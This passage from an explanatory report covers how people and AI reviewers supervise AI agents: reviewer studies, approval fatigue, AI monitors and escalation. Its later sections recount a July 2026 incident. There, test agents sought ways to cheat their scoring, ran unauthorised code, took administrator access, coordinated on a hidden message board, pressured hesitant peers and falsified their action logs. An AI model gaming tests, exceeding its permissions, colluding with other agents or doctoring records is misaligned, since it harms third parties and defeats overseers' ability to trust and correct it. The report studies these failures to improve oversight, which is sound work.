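| Operations per anaesthesiologist | Patients | Death or major complication |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

The remaining 48,555 patients had an anaesthesiologist who covered only their operation. Risk was 14% higher in relative terms at the heaviest workload in the table than at the lightest (adjusted odds ratio 1.15, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.21). The absolute difference was 0.69 percentage points, or about one more patient harmed in every 145. For the middle group the relative increase was 4%, and the confidence interval (1.01 to 1.08) only just excludes no effect.

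Nobody assigned the workloads at random, so the study cannot prove that the extra rooms caused the harm. Hospitals that give each anaesthesiologist more rooms may also be short of other staff, which would exaggerate the effect. Hospitals may also give anaesthesiologists fewer rooms when patients are very ill, which would hide some of the effect. Matching corrects only for recorded differences. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, said that others need to replicate the finding, according to the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload*.

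*Association of overlapping surgery with perioperative outcomes* found no significant overall difference in hospital deaths or complications when surgeons ran overlapping operations, although the operations took longer. Among high-risk patients, however, mortality was 5.8% with overlap and 4.7% without. An average over mostly routine cases can hide harm in the difficult ones, so a company that judges its supervision of agents by the average result could miss similar harm.

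One likely reason for the harm is that two patients need the same doctor at once. Suppose each patient needs the anaesthesiologist 10% of the time, at random. With two patients, both need help at the same moment 1% of the time. With four, at least two need help at once about 5% of the time, which is five times as often. Clashes are more common still if the operations start together and reach their riskiest stages at the same time.

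The increase in harm was modest for such a large change in workload, probably because a trained person watched every patient throughout. When one person supervises four agent sessions, nobody watches the other three while that person attends to one. The study therefore supports giving each person fewer agents when the work is riskier, and having the supervisor present for steps that could do lasting damage. It does not support running four agents at once on dangerous work, although many developers run about that many.

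Tomašev and colleagues describe the "authority gradient", an aviation term for a gap in status or experience that hinders communication. In medicine, a senior doctor may overestimate what a junior one knows and give too little instruction, while the junior doctor may be afraid to object. AI models tend to agree with their users and follow instructions, which can have the same effect even though an agent doesn't fear a senior colleague.

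### Which model fits which work

The table compares these three settings with mentoring on five assumptions that supervisors often make without noticing.

| Assumption | Professor and student | Manager and employee | Remote operator and cars | Senior clinician and rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor could do the work | Usually, given time | Often not | Can judge the scene, but seldom drives | Yes |
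| The worker knows when to ask | Partly; meetings catch the rest | Usually, but may hide mistakes | Usually, through built-in triggers | Usually, through training and alarms |
| Errors are independent | Mostly | Mostly, unless incentives push everyone the same way | No, the cars share software and surroundings | Mostly, but busy moments can coincide |
| A past record predicts | Yes, for that student | Yes, in a similar job | Yes, for the same software in familiar conditions | Yes, with formal qualifications |
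| Failure is recoverable | Usually | Varies | Usually, if the car can stop safely | Often not |

Mentoring works well when a supervisor oversees a few long projects in a field they know, such as a physics calculation or a new statistical analysis. The supervisor has time to ask questions, and the work is hard enough to require them.

The manager's approach suits work that the supervisor could not do but can judge by its results. Ferrazzi and Smith describe a purchasing agent that runs the whole process of finding suppliers within set limits on cost, quality and risk, and refers exceptions to a person. This works only if the limits cover what matters. If the company checks only the price, Holmström and Milgrom's result predicts that quality will suffer.

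Large fleets need work like the remote operator's, with many short, similar tasks that an agent can pause without harm and clear signs when it is stuck. Sorting invoices and matching them to orders is a good example, as long as a person still approves the payments. The supervisor should also read a random sample of the results, because an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask for help.

The clinician's approach is for work where a mistake could do serious and lasting damage, such as changing a hospital's live records. It requires an expert who supervises very few agents, is present for the dangerous steps and can take over. An agent supervised this closely may save little. Tomašev and colleagues note that monitoring a high-consequence task can cost so much that giving the job to a person is cheaper.

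## Why human reviewers miss errors

A supervisor who finds time to review a result can still miss its errors. Companies rely heavily on human review. Pan and colleagues studied 86 agent systems in real use and found that 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate the work, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

### Where checking breaks down

To catch a fault, a reviewer has to suspect a specific problem, look for evidence that would reveal it, understand that evidence and then correct the fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people complete these steps when they check a coding agent's work.

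Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with an agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code that visibly failed the built-in checks for another, and code with a silent defect, which passed the checks, for the third. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

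One task was to write a program that keeps a running total of a member's charges. The agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. The other 43 attempts failed at different points:

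| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested a specific requirement. Most of these participants did some checking, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own code, so reminding them to check would probably have changed little.

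Participants who failed to fix the defect usually didn't realize it. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but the longer time includes fixing it.

Programming skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. The researchers found no such link between experience of using agents and fixing these defects.

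The 39% average is specific to the tasks in this study. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% in another. The tasks were also short, and one participant said they felt too unimportant for much effort. On the other hand, a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, which is probably far more than most supervisors meet in ordinary work.

### Shortcuts that usually work

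Reviewers often judge an agent's answer by whether its approach seems sensible. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer.

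In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two displays, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a flowchart can easily make it look as if a step succeeded when it only shows that the agent attempted it.

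Similarly, several of the experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. One read the plan, asked for changes if necessary and did not care what the agent did "in between". Reading a plan is much quicker than reading code, but a reviewer who reads only the plan cannot tell whether the agent later departed from it or carried it out badly.

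Developers also relied on passing tests as proof. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they covered everything the product's designers wanted. The argument is sound, but its condition is hard to meet. Even Bun's tests missed the undersized block of storage.

Some reviewers skimmed an agent's summaries or asked it to draw a diagram of the code. Others trusted the agent most on subjects they knew little about. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. However, different models can make the same mistake, as Schwartz found in his physics calculation.

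Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and a shortcut that is usually right may well be worth using. But a supervisor who relies on the plan and the tests will see the same reassuring signs whether the code is correct or contains a silent defect.

### Automation bias and anchoring

People already showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, with systems much simpler than AI agents. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main test, the researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists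 did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

A related effect is anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their own judgement towards it. Someone who reviews an agent's work nearly always sees the agent's answer first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to weaken this influence. They had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants had to answer before they saw the advice, while others had to wait or ask for it. Taken together, these designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than when they were simply shown the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

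In both experiments, people could compare a single suggestion with the image or the meal. An agent's result may come from hundreds of steps, so reviewers have more to check and less chance of forming an independent opinion. That should make both biases worse, but neither experiment can show by how much.

### Complacency when other work competes for attention

A supervisor of several agents usually reviews one result while others are waiting. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on people who monitor automated systems and concluded that they become complacent, checking the system too little, when other tasks compete for their attention. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

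An earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) shows how this happens. Volunteers used a flight simulator in 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine for faults, some of which it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, volunteers with the constant system were much worse than the others at spotting the faults it missed. But when volunteers had only the engine to watch, they did well with either system.

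This evidence comes from flight simulators, and the agent studies do not yet include an equivalent test. In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people run three agent tasks at once, but no comparison group ran only one. If the simulator result also applies to agents, a supervisor will be most likely to miss one agent's error while writing instructions for another, particularly if the first agent has been reliable until then.

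### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person must approve many requests, most of them harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the company later gave a figure of 97%. Neither rate shows how many dangerous requests people would catch.

Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

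The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. About 83% of testers approved the command even early on. If all testers had caught it at the early group's rate, overall detection would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%.

The low stakes may explain more, because testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose. The result therefore probably understates how careful people are on real projects. Anthropic also does not report whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it did not, the testers who saw the command late may have been people who click quickly rather than people who had grown tired. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, so independent researchers should repeat it.

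### Why reliable agents are harder to check

Passi and Singh argue that an agent that nearly always works can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because its users become complacent. Part of the reason is that they rarely see a fault. A person who reads 36 results a day will see 3.6 faulty ones if one in ten is faulty, but only about one every 28 days if one in a thousand is. If that person also overlooks 30% of faults, about 40 working days will pass between catches, and each day without one gives the reviewer another reason to expect none the next day.

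Experiments on visual search suggest that people are more likely to miss things they don't expect to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. A 2007 study by Wolfe and colleagues, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that when targets are rare, people become more willing to decide that nothing is there, not less able to see the target.

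Reading code or a legal argument is slower and more complicated than searching an image, so these percentages do not transfer directly. The agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues offers a small parallel. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call it suggestive. If it is right, a single success can make people less alert.

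A reviewer can miss a larger share of a reliable agent's faults and still let fewer through, so none of this is a reason to prefer unreliable agents. Suppose the miss rates from the visual search experiment applied to 1,000 results. The reviewer would miss 16 of 100 faults if 10% of the results were faulty, and 3 of 10 if 1% were. The better agent would leave fewer errors even if the reviewer missed all 10. But the supervisor may respond to the better record by giving agents more dangerous work, where a single missed fault could do more harm than the 16 did before.

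### The case against present agent design

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi blame much of the problem on how companies design agents (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026). Users have to pursue their own goals while judging the agent's accuracy, granting permissions and anticipating what each action might cause. The interface organises information around the agent's processing instead of the user's decisions. When most decisions are routine, people answer quickly and by habit, and find it hard to switch to careful analysis mid-task.

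Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the results. A tired user may approve a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. If developers count that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next user even less likely to look closely. The agent could then get better at winning approval without getting better at the work. This risk is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not report having observed it.

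One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. In the coding experiment, people who often delegated work to agents were no better at fixing silent defects. This gives the reply some support, but a few hours with unfamiliar tasks is a weak test of adaptation.

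Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs would help reviewers but would not solve the problem, because explanations can themselves be wrong or anchor the reviewer's judgment. They also argue that no interface can make up for a reviewer who lacks expertise or has been approving requests for hours.

Their paper reviews other people's research and does not test the remedies it proposes. Passi co-wrote it, as well as the interview study and the Data & Society primer. The evidence supports the claim that today's agents are hard to oversee. It is less clear that the agents' design is the main cause, because radiologists and volunteers in flight simulators made similar mistakes with much simpler systems. Better design can probably reduce these errors but is unlikely to eliminate them.

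### Remedies tested with agents

The most obvious remedy, a better display, made little difference in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study. Their display linked each requirement and assumption to the matching part of the agent's record and put a tick beside each requirement that the agent had assessed as met. Twelve new participants judged 48 answers with this display and 48 with a standard one. They were right about 37 answers with the new display and 35 with the standard one.

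Judging by the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. They did so faster with the new one, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The researchers suspect that the ticks raised their confidence, since these appeared even where the agent was wrong about having met a requirement. The study is small, but it is a good reason to measure detection separately from speed and satisfaction when testing a new display.

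Companies can also ask people to approve fewer things. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where people blocked 13.6%. In the company's earlier evaluation, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and Anthropic advised against using it in place of careful human review of critical systems. These figures measure only the software, so they do not show that people examine the remaining requests more carefully, which Mitchell and colleagues hope for when they propose saving human attention for decisions that need it.

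It also matters which results reach the reviewer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's results and 29.6% of the other's. A company that compared the systems on accuracy alone would have missed that the second needed about a quarter less review.

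Feedback on missed errors may help reviewers catch more of them. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round, learned how their solutions had done, and then fixed 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they recognised the defects more often. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them check more thoroughly afterwards. Since every participant received feedback, the researchers can't separate its effect from that of practice. Participants' confidence also stayed about as high as before, so the feedback did not teach them to tell when they had missed something.

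### Remedies tested on older systems

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' work to see whether reviewers catch them. The 2007 visual search study supports a version of this. Brief periods with many targets and full feedback helped people stay alert through later periods with few targets and no feedback. Several other attempts to make people more cautious failed.

Planting one fault a day among 36 real results would add less than 3% to the reviewer's reading. The reviewer would see a fault every day instead of once in 28 days, and 20 planted faults a month would give a rough estimate of how many the reviewer misses. The supervisor would have to keep the planted faults from reaching customers. Reviewers might also learn to spot only the kinds of fault their employer plants. As Mitchell and colleagues warn, an employer could use the results to judge staff, which would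 turn a safety measure into surveillance.

They also recommend breaks and rotation, including turns at doing the same work without AI. The Anthropic test suggests that breaks alone would help only a little, since most testers approved the dangerous command while they were fresh. The evidence for turns at manual work is better. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used the flight simulator again and had some people take over the engine task for ten minutes. Afterwards, those people detected more of the automated system's failures than people who had never taken over. A supervisor could likewise complete one of the agents' tasks by hand occasionally, though writing a piece of software takes much longer than watching a gauge.

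Deliberate friction makes people think before they approve. For example, a system might ask what assumption the approval depends on, or have reviewers record their own view before it shows them the agent's. The experiment with meals is evidence that such designs can reduce overreliance on simple advice. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test any of these designs on agents.

Supervisors can rarely do a whole task themselves before they look at the agent's answer, but they can write down what a correct answer must look like. In the billing task, participants could have written one line stating that a charge and an equal refund total zero. This would help where most of them failed, because they would have a specific requirement to test before they saw finished code that seemed fine. Writing down requirements would also take time and knowledge of the task, and Buçinca and colleagues' results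 suggest that many people would rather not do it.

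## Supervising agents through other agents

People miss errors and have time to read only part of what agents produce, so companies increasingly have agents check other agents. The supervisor sees a sample of the results, a summary of the rest, and the cases that the reviewing agents pass on. This allows far more checking than people could do alone, but the supervisor depends on several steps, each of which can leave out information.

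### From the worker to the supervisor

Suppose a laboratory runs 200 analyses a week like the one in which the agent used one fruit fly to represent a whole group. The worker agent's trace contains the shortcut, but its report may give only the final average. A reviewing agent that compares this average with a permitted range would pass it, as the real test did. Reviewers can also lack context by design. Sumner's reviewers never saw the first agent's reasoning, so its justifications could not sway them, but they also had less information to judge by.

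If the reviewer does notice that the data from the other flies are missing, an escalation rule determines whether a person is told. If the rule forwards only failed tests, the reviewer's comment stays in a log. Even a sensible rule has to limit escalations to what people have time to review. At Anthropic, only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that software flags reaches a person.

Another agent then writes the summary. A summary such as "All 200 analyses passed, with minor comments on method" would be accurate but hide the only comment that mattered. Finally, the supervisor has to recognise the problem from a sentence or two, which is harder than recognising it from the data.

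Suppose the reviewer, the rule, the summary and the supervisor each catch 90% of the serious defects that reach them. The supervisor then deals with 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of all serious defects, although no single step looks weak. The real figure could be higher, because a defect obvious enough to be caught at the first step is more likely to be caught at the others.

### Control loss on the way down

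In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson applied similar arithmetic to instructions passed down through a company. He used control loss, the share of a principal's intention lost at each layer of delegation, to explain why firms cannot grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient. If each layer preserves 90% of the intention, four layers preserve about 66%.

The number of layers depends on how many agents each orchestrator can direct. If the supervisor and every orchestrator direct four agents each, reaching 256 workers takes four layers. If they could direct 16 each, two layers would be enough, and 81% of the supervisor's intention would survive. Halving the loss at each of the four layers would also preserve 81%. Using fewer layers therefore helps only if an orchestrator can direct 16 agents nearly as well as four.

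The 90% is an illustration, since nobody has established a typical figure for agents. Tomašev and colleagues describe one way the loss could arise. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without question. A model tends to comply with any request that does not break a firm rule, so a slight misreading near the top of the chain can pass to every agent below. They want agents to question requests that seem safe but are ambiguous. This would catch some misreadings, but it would also interrupt the supervisor more often.

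One advantage agents have over a company's middle managers is that an orchestrator can attach the supervisor's exact words to every subtask. This should prevent details from being lost in retelling, though two agents can still interpret the same words differently.

### Choosing what the supervisor reads

The supervisor of 15 agents could read only 36 of the day's 240 results. If a filter puts half of the 4.8 serious defects among those 36, the supervisor catches about 1.7 a day instead of about 0.5, and misses 3.1 instead of 4.3. Even with a perfect filter, the supervisor would still miss 1.4, because they overlook 30% of the defects in the results they read.

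An AI reviewer has to avoid false alarms as well as find defects. Suppose it flags 80% of the defective results and 10% of the sound ones, which comes to about 27 results a day, four of them defective. The supervisor can read them all and catches 2.7 defects. If the reviewer flags 20% of the sound results instead, it flags 51 results a day, but the supervisor has time to read only 36 and catches 1.9 defects.

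With the better filter, about one in seven results the supervisor reads is defective, up from one in 50. The research on rare targets suggests that this higher rate would also help the supervisor stay alert.

The supervisor still needs to know what the filter misses, and can't learn that from flagged results. The supervisor could use the nine spare readings each day to check unflagged results at random, but would find a missed defect only about once in 35 working days. Planting defects, which can also test human reviewers, would measure how much the filter misses much faster.

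### What AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers do well on some narrow tasks. Anthropic's automated check, for example, blocked many more dangerous commands than people did. OpenAI has a similar reviewer for actions that need elevated permissions. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, preliminary experiments showed that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested from a serious incident in July 2026. The report does not give the number of records tested or how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

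Working out what an agent did over several days is much harder than reviewing a single command. To investigate the same incident, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts in six days at OpenAI (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at a million tokens each, one person reading full time would have needed about 34 years to read them all.

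The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, often through layers of subagents, which cost roughly $400,000 in model use. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis that was hard to understand and often did not highlight the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

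The reviewers could also be too lenient. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless-sounding description. The reviewing agent did not clearly report that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to recheck the case, it suggested that the first reviewer may have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

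METR concluded that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But the investigators did not have enough time to cover this much material without agents. They checked what they could and disclosed that other errors probably remain. A supervisor who reads only a finished summary would not know to add that warning.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

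A second reviewer helps most when it misses different defects from the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of defects. If their errors are independent, 4% of defects (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If they always miss the same defects, 20% still get through. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 10% get through, two and a half times as many as the supervisor would expect from independent checks.

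Adding reviewers does little to catch defects that they all tend to miss. If each reviewer misses 20% of defects, three reviewers with independent errors would together miss 0.8%, while three identical reviewers would miss 20%.

Models do share errors, even when they come from different companies. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, they would match by chance a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors. These were exam-style questions rather than reviews of agents' work, so the 60% doesn't apply directly to the calculation above, but it suggests that the 4% is very optimistic.

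METR's investigators also risked their reviewers siding with the agents under review. GPT-5.6 Sol powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and those agents had knowingly taken part in activity outside their tasks. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

Reviewing with a different model should reduce the overlap, and giving reviewers different evidence may also help. A check that uses no language model, such as Nguyen's comparison with an established program, is even less likely to share a model's blind spots.

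### Weaker judges and stronger systems

A reviewer can also be less capable than the agent it reviews. Scalable oversight is research on how weaker judges, human or AI, can supervise stronger systems with AI help. One method is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and the judge chooses between them. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about a text they could not see. They were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate between models that had read it. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

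The debaters in that experiment could support their claims with quotations, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. A judge evaluating a week of an agent's research has no such fixed text to rely on, so debate may help less there.

How well oversight works also depends on the gap in ability between judge and system. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues modelled oversight as a contest between players of unequal ability, using results from four games. They examined a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, at which the stronger player is expected to score about 91%. Even with intermediate models bridging the gap, each supervising a somewhat stronger one, they estimated a 52% chance of successful oversight in debate and 10% in a game about finding a hidden flaw in code. The chances fell further as the gap grew.

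These estimates come from simplified games, and the gap is often small because many companies now review agents with models of similar ability. But choosing a reviewer is difficult, because a copy of the worker can follow the work but is likely to share its blind spots, while an older or smaller model may differ more but understand less.

### The Hugging Face incident

Reviewers that examine one agent at a time can also miss what a group is doing. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that should have worked in isolation. METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

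The agents seem to have wanted clues about how the test scored them. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they looked for a general method of cheating. They already had a way to work out the hidden text but believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

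OpenAI had deliberately run the test without many of the safeguards in its products, including the AI reviewer of individual actions. The incident therefore provides little evidence about how often such reviewers fail, but much better evidence about escalation, because people at OpenAI saw parts of the problem several times. The table draws on two OpenAI sources, its technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

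| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission during training | An internal team saw an agent use the message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Used a message board during an ExploitGym run | On-call staff traced a security alert to this activity and advised that the run could continue |
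| 4–6 July | Overloaded a shared internal service after gaining administrator access to it | Responders found the access and rebuilt the service, but their leaders did not realise how important the messages were |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board, a day after testing resumed | OpenAI reports no response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI reports no response |
| 16–17 July | Continued to target OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
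| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure | A new alert led to an investigation, which linked the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July |

OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, almost eight weeks after its staff first saw the message board and ten days after the attack began. This chronology comes mostly from OpenAI, because METR's investigation did not cover the company's detection and response.

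The alert of 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders had already linked the suspicious activity to agents using a message board. The alert was true and their explanation was roughly correct, but they decided the test did not need to stop. A week later, the leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the agents' communication was, although another team had seen some of it in May. Information was lost between people, much as it can be lost between a reviewing agent and a summary.

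OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that California has since sued the company, alleging inadequate safeguards and monitoring.

### Why checking each agent was not enough

Some transcripts contained passages that would have alarmed any reader. Agents wrote openly that the attack was outside their task, and many expressed excitement at finding the message board. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, a random sample of 36 would have had a 77% chance of including at least one of the 1,200. But a reader would have had to find those passages in a transcript of perhaps millions of tokens, and could not have learned from one transcript how many agents were involved.

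METR found agents that deliberately risked failing their tasks to gather information for the group, and some crashed or ended their own runs as a result. A reviewer who looked at one of these runs on its own and checked only whether the agent had completed its task would have recorded an ordinary failure, even though the other agents learned something from it.

The group also had coordinators. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Nobody could see that structure without connecting one agent's messages to another's actions.

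Agents adopted each other's goals as well. OpenAI describes one that paused when it recognised it was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. In a company, a colleague's doubts might have stopped the plan, but about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in.

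The reviewers' evidence was also not entirely reliable, because agents in at least 96 transcripts had falsified some of the entries that recorded their actions. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. Still, the AI classifier that METR used to look for such changes missed several. An agent that expects another agent to review its record has a reason to alter it, so a supervisor needs at least one record that the workers cannot edit.

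### Watching the group

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats failures that arise from interactions between agents as a separate category from the failures of single agents. It also distinguishes three kinds of system by who can control them: those where one organisation governs every agent, those where several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments where agents meet and nobody is in charge.

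OpenAI's test was of the first kind and should have been the easiest to control, since the company could have stopped every agent. But once the agents reached Hugging Face, they damaged systems that OpenAI could neither monitor nor repair. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised they were its own.

Reviewing every interaction separately would be hopeless. Twelve hundred agents form 719,400 pairs, compared with 105 for 15 agents. But agents that communicate usually do so through a few shared places, where a supervisor can look for patterns:

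- contact between agents that should be working separately
- a sudden rise in traffic on a shared service
- many agents working on something other than their assigned tasks

The July outage was a signal of the second kind. The tasks offered another clue. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. A supervisor could have watched the agents assigned these tasks more closely, or let them report that a task seemed impossible and stop.

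Speed is a further difficulty. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. A daily summary could have arrived after nearly all of them had joined.

### Who has to justify continuing

OpenAI has since extended the automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning and actions, which had focused mainly on internal coding rather than research tests like this one. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company also used the incident to make its retrospective reviews better at detecting this type of behaviour. If the current monitor includes those improvements, it may do less well on new kinds of problems.

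Staff received an earlier alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so alerting them sooner would not have been enough. The new escalation rule may be the more important change. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, responders should have stopped the test in June if the monitor had classed the alert as severe, since they had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds, much as Aurora's trucks pull over when no assistant answers.

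The disruption such a rule causes depends on how often it stops harmless work. Suppose 19 of every 20 severe alerts are false alarms. Any false alarm that staff cannot dismiss within half an hour will halt an experiment, so they will have good reason to ask for a higher threshold. That would mean fewer interruptions but also fewer chances to stop an attack like this one early.

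## What people lose when they stop doing the work

Supervisors still have to recognise faults in agents' output, however well the agents filter and summarise it. Most supervisors learned to do this by doing the work themselves. Once agents take over the work, supervisors get less practice and know less about how each result was produced. They also hand over many small decisions that shape the result. Beginners may never gain the experience that today's supervisors rely on.

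### Skills that go unused

The more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is happening, so they are least prepared to take over when it matters most. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, and Mitchell and colleagues apply it to AI agents. The cases left for people also tend to be the hardest, so a developer who steps in only when an agent is stuck gets no easy problems to practise on.

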